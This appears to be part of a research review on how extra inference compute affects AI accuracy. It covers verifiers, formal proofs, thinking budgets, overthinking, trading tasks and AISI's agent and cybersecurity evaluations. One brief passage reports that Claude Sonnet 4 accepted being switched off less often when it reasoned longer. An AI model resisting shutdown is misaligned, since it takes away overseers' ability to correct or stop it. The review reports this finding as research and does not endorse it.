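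### Judging the work of agents

The results for recent agents are more modest. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare complete runs. A judge that gives whole-number scores often rates two runs equally. The paper's method instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, which produces fine-grained scores and almost no ties. It also repeats each comparison and scores several aspects of a run separately.

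On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks for agents using a computer's command line, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1% of single runs. With five runs per task, at least one run succeeded on 92.1% of tasks, and the verifier picked a successful run for 86.5%. The verifier therefore gained 3.4 percentage points over a single run, out of the 9 possible if it had always picked a successful run when there was one.

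For SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software issues, the researchers took one run from each of three models. Average accuracy was 76.1% and coverage was 84.4%. The verifier's choices scored 78.2%, only 1.4 points more than the 76.8% from always using the best model, Claude Opus 4.5.

Judging the same runs more often brings limited improvement. Kwok and colleagues found that the verifier scored a successful run above a failed one 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with sixteen. Averaging removes random variation between evaluations, but not errors that the verifier makes consistently. If a judge prefers a certain wrong answer in 60% of its evaluations, the majority of a hundred evaluations will almost always favour that answer.

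Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, separated these two kinds of error in models judging their own answers. If a model ranks a wrong answer above a correct one with probability q, the error can be written as

q = q² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. When q is close to 1, the variance is almost zero but the ranking is almost always wrong. The researchers found that extra judging reduced the variance, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. They estimated that bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error at very large budgets.

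The paper's method, SCORPIO, has the model score small random groups of answers together and repeats this with new groups. It raised peak accuracy by up to 7 percentage points over earlier methods. With 128 samples per problem, accuracy still levelled off 14.3 points below coverage on average, across two models and three benchmarks. With eight runs per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy levelled off 9 points below its coverage. In a preliminary test, using other models as judges reduced the bias, which supports combining verifiers with different weaknesses.

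Some methods avoid selection by having a model merge several answers into new ones, but this can spread mistakes. Buvanesh and colleagues tested one such method on programming problems over ten rounds. Increasing the pool from 8 answers to 128 used about 16 times as much compute and lowered final accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, the share of answers containing tool calls that the test did not support rose from 5.8% initially to 40% by the last round. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the answers after each round reversed the decline in accuracy.

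### Formal proofs

Selection is much easier in formal mathematics. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against the stated theorem. A proof it accepts can be submitted without further checking, so accuracy is almost as high as coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean. A separate program replayed the proof through a fresh kernel and checked that the model had not changed the statement or added an assumption. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), at an average cost of about $10 for each one settled.

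The share of problems settled rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, without a clear plateau. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random subset of 100 problems. These were single long runs, in which the agent could test its drafts in Lean, rather than many independent samples. The result still shows that delivered accuracy can grow logarithmically when the checker is reliable. The problems had no answer key, so the same procedure works on new questions.

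The remaining errors are mostly in the statement rather than the proof. Adamczewski rechecked the 147 results with a second program. It did not confirm five of them, because their formal statements had an unusual defect, but it accepted two other proofs for which the first program had run out of resources, so the corrected total was 144. A formal statement may also not say what the mathematician meant. Another model had translated these conjectures into Lean, and Adamczewski thinks it likely that some translations are wrong and that the wrong ones are easier to settle.

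Formal checking can also miss correct work. A model may find a valid argument but fail to write it in Lean, or the checker may run out of time. *h1* (2026) reports that every attempt its proof-writing system made at Erdős problem 125 hit Lean's time limits. More attempts may produce a proof that Lean can check in time, but they cannot make an unreliable verifier more accurate.

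## Experiments that vary how long a model thinks

A single chain of reasoning ends in one answer, so lengthening it avoids having to choose among samples. But the length is hard to control. Experimenters can ask the model to think more or less, cut its reasoning short, or make it continue, and their choice of method can affect the result.

### The first curves

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) contains two charts of o1's single-attempt accuracy on AIME, one showing that it rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other that it rises with the compute used to answer. Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes the relationship between accuracy and answering compute as log-linear. The axes have no numbers, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the gain per tenfold increase in compute. The announcement also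 does not explain how OpenAI varied the thinking time.

At its highest setting, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 exams with one answer per problem, while GPT-4o averaged 12%. The gap reflects training as well as length, because o1 had learned through reinforcement learning how to use a long chain of thought. A vote among 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%, so more compute could still help beyond a single chain of thought. The longer thinking also made o1 slower, and it took 70 hours on 400 public ARC puzzles, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o.

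Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, allowed a cleaner comparison because developers could vary the same model's thinking budget, set in tokens. Anthropic found that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens allowed. However, Anthropic's developer documentation page *Extended thinking* describes the budget only as a target, and Claude often stops short of it. If accuracy levels off at larger budgets, the reason may be that the model isn't using the extra tokens rather than that longer thinking doesn't help.

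The open model s1-32B, also from 2025, came with a stricter control called budget forcing. If the model starts to finish early, the software adds the word "Wait" and the model continues reasoning. When the budget runs out, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking, and the model has to answer. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) applied this method to s1-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, another open reasoning model of the same size. They tested the models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with budgets of up to 16,000 tokens, about twice the usual maximum in earlier work.

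| Thinking tokens | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Gain per doubling | s1-32B | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | | 24.8% | |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 4.8 points | 33.2% | 4.2 points |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 8.7 points | 41.8% | 8.6 points |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 7.3 points | 47.1% | 5.3 points |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 1.1 points | 45.8% | −1.3 points |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that each additional 500 tokens brought a smaller gain, but this also happens under logarithmic growth. Between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-32B gained only about 0.9 points per 500 tokens, but this added up to 7.3 points for the doubling. Growth falls below logarithmic after 8,000 tokens, when doubling the budget brings almost nothing.

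Both models scored highest at 12,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-32B's score then fell 0.9 points by 16,000 tokens, which is less than the 1.7 points that each of the 60 problems is worth. A change that small should be impossible under the procedure the researchers describe, which produces one deterministic answer per problem at each budget. The figures therefore support a plateau better than a decline. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a difference of about five questions.

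### Natural length and imposed length

When a model sets its own thinking length, its longest answers are often the least accurate. Zhou and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-32B without budget forcing on 560 problems from AIME and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The model was right 71.9% of the time when it used fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% of the time when it used more than 12,000. But when they forced it to use 12,000 tokens instead of 4,000 on AIME, accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points.

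These results are compatible because models write longer answers to harder problems. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems using 2,000 tokens each and 40% of hard problems using 10,000 tokens each. Its long answers are less accurate than its short ones. But if cutting it off at 2,000 tokens would reduce its accuracy on the hard problems to 10%, the extra 8,000 tokens raise that accuracy by 30 percentage points.

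*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the natural pattern. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% on the easiest puzzles to 5.7% on those that are hard for people. Over the same range, the tested models' average output rose from 4,000–11,000 tokens, depending on the model, to 20,000–61,000. The correlation between token count and accuracy was −0.58. The models struggled on hard puzzles despite writing a great deal, but this doesn't show that they would have done better by writing less.

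A third design compares several answers to the same question. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, drew five answers per question, ranked them by length and calculated accuracy at each rank. Every rank includes every question, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot produce a trend in accuracy across ranks. But an early mistake can still cause a longer answer, because the model may run into a contradiction and spend thousands of tokens trying to resolve it.

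Gema and colleagues also controlled how long the models thought, either by asking for a given amount of thinking in the prompt or by using a built-in setting. On a set of logic puzzles, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini rose overall as the requested amount increased. But when the models chose their own length, their longer answers to the same puzzles were less accurate. An experimenter who used only the lengths the models chose would have concluded that thinking less would help.

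Imposing a budget is the better test of what extra thinking does, but it also introduces biases. The word "Wait" can imply that something is wrong, which may lead a model to reconsider a correct answer. Cutting the reasoning off partway forces the model to guess, when it might have planned a shorter solution if it had been told the limit.

### Effort settings on newer models

Precise token budgets are becoming less common. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models no longer accept them. Developers choose an effort level instead, and the model sets the amount of thinking for each question. Experiments can still compare the same questions at different effort levels, but they no longer fix the amount of thinking.

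Companies produce these levels in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) explains that Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning, while during training Kimi K3's developers penalised runs that went over a token budget. DeepSeek-V4 learned from several specialist models, each trained with a different penalty for length.

The same label can mean very different amounts of thinking. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a test of ambiguous wording, Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 1,076 reasoning tokens at its "max" level, while GPT-5.2 used 7,611 at "xhigh". *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 offer an "xhigh" level while Gemini 3.1 Pro stops at "high", so ranking models at their highest settings may partly rank them by how long they think.

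*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that output length and accuracy both rose smoothly with a single model's effort setting on eight benchmarks of competition mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The model reached 100% on AIME 2026, so that test cannot measure any benefit from further thinking.

The same model benefited less consistently from more thinking when it worked as a coding agent. Its developers tested it on two sets of software and command-line tasks with three scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. More effort always made runs longer, but it correlated only weakly with success. On one of the task sets, extra effort changed the score least with Claude Code, which used few extra tokens. With DeepSeek's own minimal scaffold, the score started lowest and rose the most, but the model also used the most tokens. The benefit of extra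 thinking therefore depended partly on what the scaffold already provided.

### Abandoning correct answers

Researchers use "overthinking" for two problems. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) used it for wasted computation, when a model keeps reasoning about a question it could have answered much sooner. Further training on the model's own outputs reduced the waste without lowering its scores. The more serious problem is harmful overthinking, when a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it.

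Zhou and colleagues recorded each answer at intervals of 500 tokens and counted how often it changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. At low token budgets, most changes were improvements. They report that harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones from about 7,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-32B and from about 5,000 for s1-32B.

However, the published counts cannot be right as described. The researchers present them as totals of the changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens. These totals can only shrink as the starting budget rises, but the number of harmful changes grows from 31 to 83. From 12,000 tokens onward, the paper lists 79 harmful changes and 24 helpful ones, a net loss of 55 answers out of 60, but accuracy fell by less than a point over the same range. The crossover at 7,000 tokens is therefore doubtful, especially as accuracy was still rising there.

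The individual cases are better evidence that the problem exists. The researchers read 80 of the harmful changes, and in 54 the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it reached the correct answer, 220, within 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had written that it might have counted some cases twice and changed the answer to 198. In another 16, the model tried a second valid method and made an error in it. In the other ten, the text became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason.

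To rule out an effect of budget forcing, Zhou and colleagues point to the model's natural answers, which also become less accurate as they get longer. Problem difficulty confounds this comparison too, as described above. Of the natural answers longer than 8,000 tokens, 78% were to problems in the two hardest of MATH-500's five levels.

A correct intermediate answer is also easier to recognise afterwards, with the answer key, than during the run. Reconsidering sometimes leads a model to abandon a correct answer, but it also lets the model fix early mistakes. Extra thinking helps on balance only if the model is more likely to detect a wrong answer than to doubt a right one. This resembles the problem of an unreliable verifier, except that the model is checking its own work within a single run.

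### Tasks on which accuracy falls

Gema and colleagues set out to construct questions on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. They found little sign of this on existing arithmetic tests, where accuracy stayed high at every reasoning length, so they built three kinds of task.

The first kind hides a trivial question among distractions. For example, a prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add several statements about probabilities, and then ask for the number of fruits. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% when the distractions were pieces of Python code. Accuracy fell both when longer reasoning was requested and when the model reasoned longer on its own, so differences between runs cannot explain all of the decline. In its reasoning,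 the model tried to use every detail in the prompt, sometimes considering the simple answer before returning to the irrelevant numbers.

Other models behaved differently. With five numerical distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest when the length was left to the model, but the researchers saw no such drop when they requested the length. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with the numerical distractions and improved with longer requested reasoning when the distractions were code. It had trouble with questions that resembled a well-known puzzle. Some were worded like the birthday paradox, which is about shared birthdays, but asked only how many rooms the text mentioned. Adding more distractions made o3 more accurate on these, apparently because they hid the resemblance and kept it from applying the puzzle's solution.

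In the second kind of task, models predicted 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time correlated with the real grades at 0.73, far more strongly than the other facts did. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing the model the details and grades of 8 or 16 other students largely removed the problem. Results varied between models, and Qwen3-32B improved with longer thinking even without examples.

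The third kind consisted of 200 logic puzzles in which the solver works out who has which property from a list of clues. Even the largest puzzle needs only about 6,400 tokens if the model makes no mistakes, well under the limit of 16,000. In short answers, models tended to work through the clues in order, while in long ones they tried many possible arrangements and repeatedly questioned earlier deductions. The clear decline in accuracy with length appeared when models chose how long to think. When they were asked for a particular length, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as that length increased.

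These experiments show that long reasoning can itself be harmful, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks to produce that result. Real prompts often contain distractions, since users paste in whole documents and search tools return irrelevant pages. Questions as easy as counting two fruits are less typical, and when a model is already almost always right after little thinking, more thinking can hardly improve its accuracy but can lower it.

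Reasoning length also affected some of the models' answers about themselves. When asked whether it accepted being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with much more. For o3, the figure rose from 72% to 76%. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

### Problem size, answer length and errors

Knowing how much thinking a problem needs and how often that thinking goes wrong helps show what a longer budget can achieve. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, using tasks whose size they could adjust. The tasks were to add n numbers, check whether n brackets match, decide whether a string of n zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list of n.

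The researchers generated 100 problems for each task at each of 12 sizes, from 2 to 500. They tested five models of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They then used Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each unknown, to fit a curve to the success rate:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)·e^(−n/ν).

Here p₀ is the success rate extrapolated to a problem of size zero, and p∞ is the rate for extremely large problems. On yes-or-no tasks, p∞ can be about 50% because the model can guess. The constant ν is a problem size that sets how quickly success declines. If p₀ is 1 and p∞ is zero, success is 37% at size ν and 14% at twice that size.

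For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6 (95% range 1.4 to 1.8). Larger models could therefore handle larger problems, but the improvement was less than proportional to their size.

The length of correct answers grew as a power law, in proportion to n^α. For the list task, α was between 0.52 and 0.57, so a list twice as long required only about 1.45 times as many tokens. Larger models did not consistently write shorter correct answers than smaller ones.

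A constant risk of a fatal mistake at each step would explain the exponential decline, as in the earlier example of a model that never corrects itself. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses this as its starting model for programming-style mathematics problems, but acknowledges that real reasoning is more structured because one good insight can replace a long calculation.

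Laber and colleagues gave every run the same limit of 75,000 tokens and counted unfinished runs as wrong. Their two relationships still have a consequence for budgets, which the following invented example illustrates. It assumes that ν is 100, α is 0.55, p₀ is 1 and p∞ is zero, and that a correct answer to a problem of size 100 takes 1,000 tokens.

| Problem size | Tokens in a correct answer | Success rate | Average attempts per success |
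|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 200 | 1,460 | 14% | 7.4 |
| 400 | 2,140 | 1.8% | 55 |
| 800 | 3,140 | 0.03% | 3,000 |

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the model cannot finish a problem of size 200. A limit of 1,500 gives it a 14% chance of success. Raising the limit to 15,000 doesn't improve that chance unless the model uses the extra tokens to find and fix its mistakes. Enough tokens are easy to provide even for the largest problems, so the obstacle there is the model's errors.

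If the model can recognise a failed attempt and start again, extra tokens help, but the returns are again logarithmic. In this example, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 230 to the problem size the model can manage. Hasan and colleagues found that longer runs by GPT-5.5 on olympiad proofs worked much like fresh attempts, which is consistent with this.

The same relationships could produce a curve that rises steadily and then flattens. Suppose a benchmark has problems from size 1 to 1,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of the budget multiplies the size of the largest problem the model can finish by 3.5, so it can finish another 18% of the problems. At first the model gets most of these new problems right, and accuracy rises by a similar amount with each doubling. Once the new problems are several times larger than ν, the model gets almost all of them wrong,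 and the curve levels off. A stronger model has a larger ν, so its accuracy keeps rising up to larger budgets.

This is only one possible explanation of the plateau. The four tasks all have simple, reliable procedures, and the models all belong to one older family. They were also built from different base models, which may account for some of the differences between model sizes.

### Thinking longer about stock prices

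A model can often check its steps as it works through a mathematics problem, but it can't check a forecast of next week's share prices this way. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether more thinking improves trading decisions, holding the data, instructions and trading rules fixed.

On each of 241 trading days in 2024, DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored the same 100 American shares. Each model received three kinds of input: market figures, news with company names, and news without them. A simulated portfolio bought the ten shares with the highest scores, bet against the ten with the lowest and held each position for five days, with trading costs deducted.

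The main comparison, between low reasoning and the least reasoning each model allowed, gave nine results, one for each combination of model and input. More reasoning did better in six and worse in three, but none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The largest difference was a gain of 6.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per day, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.2 to 19.6. Over 252 trading days, that is about 16 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 18 to a gain of 49.

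These intervals are so wide that the true effect could be large enough to matter to any investor. Chen and Wang therefore conclude that they found no reliable benefit, without claiming that the benefit is zero.

To test repeatability, the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the days. For DeepSeek with anonymous news, low reasoning reduced returns in all three runs, by an average of 9.0 basis points per day (interval 1.8 to 16.2). A single run over the full year with the same input showed a gain of 1.4. Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but adds no new market days, so the loss may be specific to those 48 dates. Maximum reasoning did not beat no reasoning with any of the three inputs.

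The two models also did very different amounts of thinking. GPT-5.6 Luna used about 371,000 reasoning tokens in total. Even if all of them came from the low setting, that is only about 90 per request, and each request covered 25 shares. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 reasoning tokens per request across its three reasoning levels. The GPT result therefore provides almost no evidence about long thinking, so the DeepSeek result is more relevant.

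*Quant-Arena* (2026) tested models as agents that design trading strategies. For six of the nine models, the highest effort level did not give the best score. Opus scored 44.3 out of 100 at medium effort and 41.4 at maximum, and Gemini fell from 43.0 to 35.4. Astra rose from 43.7 to 51.3 when effort went above "high", because it added a rule that kept its money in cash on most days. Chance may explain many of these differences, since only 38 runs covered every effort level of the nine models. The Astra result suggests that extra effort can work by changing one important decision, which would make a smooth curve unlikely.

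### Which tasks gain, level off or get worse

The most consistent gains are on mathematics, science and programming questions that a model can solve in steps and has not yet mastered. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) compared nine models on eight kinds of task. On logical satisfiability problems, which require finding values that meet a long list of conditions, GPT-4o scored 13% and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 96%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 48% and 78%. These differences again include the effect of training, so they show the benefit of using a reasoning model more than the benefit of letting a model think longer.

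The advantage shrank as problems became harder, and it varied by subject. All the reasoning models did worse on the chemistry and biology questions in GPQA, even though they used more tokens on them. Models with similar scores also differed in how many tokens they used. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other on AIME 2025, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

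Accuracy levels off when something other than thinking time limits the model. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested this with 85 questions that require close inspection of an image. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to its highest level increased the cost almost a hundredfold and accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two questions to nine. Claude Fable 5 did no better at 31 times the cost. People scored far higher. The paper attributes the failures to the models' inability to extract the right details from the image, which longer reasoning about the wrong details can't correct.

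Misleading text can turn the gain from longer thinking into a loss. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested reasoning models with and without distracting text, ranking five answers per question by length. Without distractions, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks, one of multi-step questions and one of customer-service tasks, and less accurate on two others. With the most harmful distractions, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark. The models chose these lengths themselves, so confusion may have made some answers longer, but the results agree with the decline in accuracy that Gema and colleagues found when they requested longer reasoning.

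For agents, effort affects actions as well as thinking. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents, in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs. Results may differ with much larger budgets used over long runs with tools.

The best length also depends on how hard the problem is, even within a single subject. On MATH-500, Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-32B did best with about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and 7,500 on the hardest. They also stopped runs when the model showed signs of hesitation, such as repeatedly changing its answer, which kept 97% of the peak accuracy on AIME with 60% of the compute.

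## Agents tested with budgets of millions of tokens

Agents can use millions of tokens on a single task, so researchers can follow the curve over a much wider range than with single answers. The broadest study of this kind, AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), compared 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run.

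These budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent typically rereads its history at every step, so 100 steps with a history of 100,000 tokens use 10 million tokens for reading alone. A million tokens of agent budget therefore includes much less thinking than a million reasoning tokens.

### The AISI experiment

Six of the models worked on five sets of tasks: TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench Hard (medical conversations, which a judge model marks against criteria written by doctors). McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests. Ten models had attempted a suite of 71 short challenges, and five had attempted a long simulated exercise called The Last Ones.

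On the five main benchmarks, each model had five runs per task with feedback and five without. With feedback, the software showed the model whether each answer was right and stopped the run at the first correct one. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, it reported the points scored. Without feedback, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model. The software ended the run early if a judge model rated three or more answers in a row as equivalent.

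For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The cumulative curve is then

S(t) = (runs with a correct answer within t tokens) / (all runs).

On HealthBench, a run instead gets credit for its best score. It keeps that credit even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, so the curve can never fall and these charts can't show when overthinking makes answers worse.

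The low-budget points on the curve also come from agents that still had a large budget left. In a note on measures of agent ability, the research organisation METR (2026) points out that progress within one run is comparable with separate runs at different budgets only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knows it has a million tokens may choose a quicker approach than one that knows it has ten million.

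McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as having levelled off if

(S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2 < 1 percentage point,

where "cap" is the largest budget tested. The left-hand side is the gain from the last doubling, converted to a gain per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling has to add less than 0.3 points. This is a demanding test for a plateau. On FrontierMath, which had 12 problems and so 60 runs per curve, a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and counts as continued growth. On TerminalBench, two late successes out of 430 runs are enough.

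### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The researchers compared their budgets with the largest ones in common use. The table shows the average gain across the six models, combining results with and without feedback. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
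| FrontierMath | 1M tokens | 10M tokens | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 5M tokens | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3M tokens | 10M tokens | 1.3 points | about 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16M tokens | 30M tokens | 0.3 points | about 1 point |
| HealthBench | 16,000 tokens | 10M tokens | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

Scores rose more per tenfold increase in token budget on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam. The raw gain on TerminalBench was almost as small as on SWE-Bench Pro, but its budget rose by only 37%. By the plateau rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, but they had levelled off on HealthBench within its usual budget of 16,000.

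Several of these figures are rough. The FrontierMath result comes from 12 public problems, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data, and the gain varied widely between models. The usual limits for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench originally counted output tokens, while the AISI budgets also include input, so the true increase in budget was smaller than it appears in the table.

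AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* reports a much larger gain for software tasks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The results differ mainly because the post starts from 1 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues started from 7.3 million and 16 million and so left out most of the rise.

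Either starting point is defensible because published tests vary widely. TerminalBench sets a separate time limit for each task, with a median of 15 minutes and a maximum of 3.3 hours. The researchers estimated how many tokens their own agents had used by those times and took the figure for the longest limit. For SWE-Bench Pro, where step limits range from 50 to 250, they used 250. An evaluator who uses the lower end of these ranges stops at about 0.9 million tokens on TerminalBench and 0.5 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and misses far more than the table shows.

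The gain on SWE-Bench Pro may also be small because few runs were still going, and raising a limit that agents seldom reach can hardly change their score. With feedback, 68.7% of runs ended in a correct answer, 31.0% ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only 0.3% used all 30 million tokens. Without feedback, 7.9% used all 30 million. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a model would achieve if it kept trying new approaches for another 14 million tokens.

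### Several answers in one run

On the cumulative curve, a run counts as correct if any of its answers is correct. The curve therefore measures coverage within a single run, with successive answers in place of separate samples. These answers are not independent, because the model can see its earlier ones and is instructed either to refine them or to try something substantially different.

With feedback, the run stops at the correct answer, so the agent returns every correct answer it finds. This is realistic only for users who have an equally good way to check answers. Without feedback, someone still has to pick out the correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues tried counting only the first or the last answer in these runs. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench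 Pro, where models kept the correct solutions they found.

The table shows how much the additional answers raised the success rate above that of the first answer, and how many answers it took to get 90% of that gain.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Answers for 90% of the gain, without / with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points | 12 / 13 |
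| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 points | 15.7 points | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 points | 12.4 points | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 3 / 3 |

Feedback on whether an answer was correct made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model has no tools to test an answer, so the message that its answer is wrong is the only new information it gets. Without that message, 98% of runs ended because the model repeated itself. On TerminalBench, an agent can run its program to see whether it works, which may be why feedback matters less there.

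The feedback reveals very little about the problem and mainly stops the model from settling on a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, successful runs with feedback took slightly more answers than successful runs without it, which suggests that feedback kept the search going rather than making it more efficient. Feedback also lets the model keep guessing until it is right, although the researchers limited this by excluding multiple-choice questions.

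HealthBench seems to contradict the earlier table, since extra answers added 14 points on average while extra tokens added almost nothing. But the two results use different scores. To compare answers, the researchers applied a pass mark of 0.38 to HealthBench's continuous score, so a small improvement near the mark can turn a failure into a success. Several short answers can also fit within the usual 16,000 tokens, and the token comparison leaves out any improvement below that point.

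*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents that try to improve another model by training it further. When the goal was a better score on GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget. The second half, about 11 million tokens, added 2.1 points. On HumanEval, the first half added 51.8 points and the second half added 9.8.

Logarithmic growth also produces most of its gains early, because the second half of any budget is only one doubling. A log-linear curve that starts to rise after one-eightieth of the budget makes 16% of its total gain in the second half, which matches the HumanEval result. To match GSM8K, the curve would have to start rising after about a thousandth of the budget, so growth there was probably slower than logarithmic. On AIME 2025, the hardest goal, the agents stopped improving because they spent the extra tokens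 refining their initial strategy when the task required a different one.

### Cybersecurity tasks

The clearest logarithmic curves for agents come from cybersecurity, where software can check whether an agent has reached its goal. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests with the security company Irregular. AISI gave each agent up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps. In AISI's results, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks at least once with 50 million tokens but never with 10 million.

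Even at the 50-million-token limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and never as much as $60. Testing becomes expensive because many tasks are each run several times, and because each equal gain in success rate requires multiplying the number of tokens. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If its success rate follows a log-linear curve, it gains 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens and would need more than two billion tokens to reach 60%.

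To help choose a budget, AISI and Irregular suggest using cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that fail anyway. Evaluators can look for the budget that minimizes it.

That budget can be much too small to show what a model can do. In the same illustration, if every run used its whole budget and the curve were log-linear, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the 2-million budget and 167 million at the 50-million budget. The minimum is about 37 million, at a budget of 2.9 million. A tester who stopped there would see a success rate of only 8%, compared with 30% at the 50-million budget. Tokens per success is better suited to estimating what an economical user would do.

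AISI's longest runs are on multi-step exercises. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* that the number of steps agents completed rose log-linearly with the token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%. With a 59% gain, an agent that completed ten steps with the smaller budget would complete about sixteen with the larger one.

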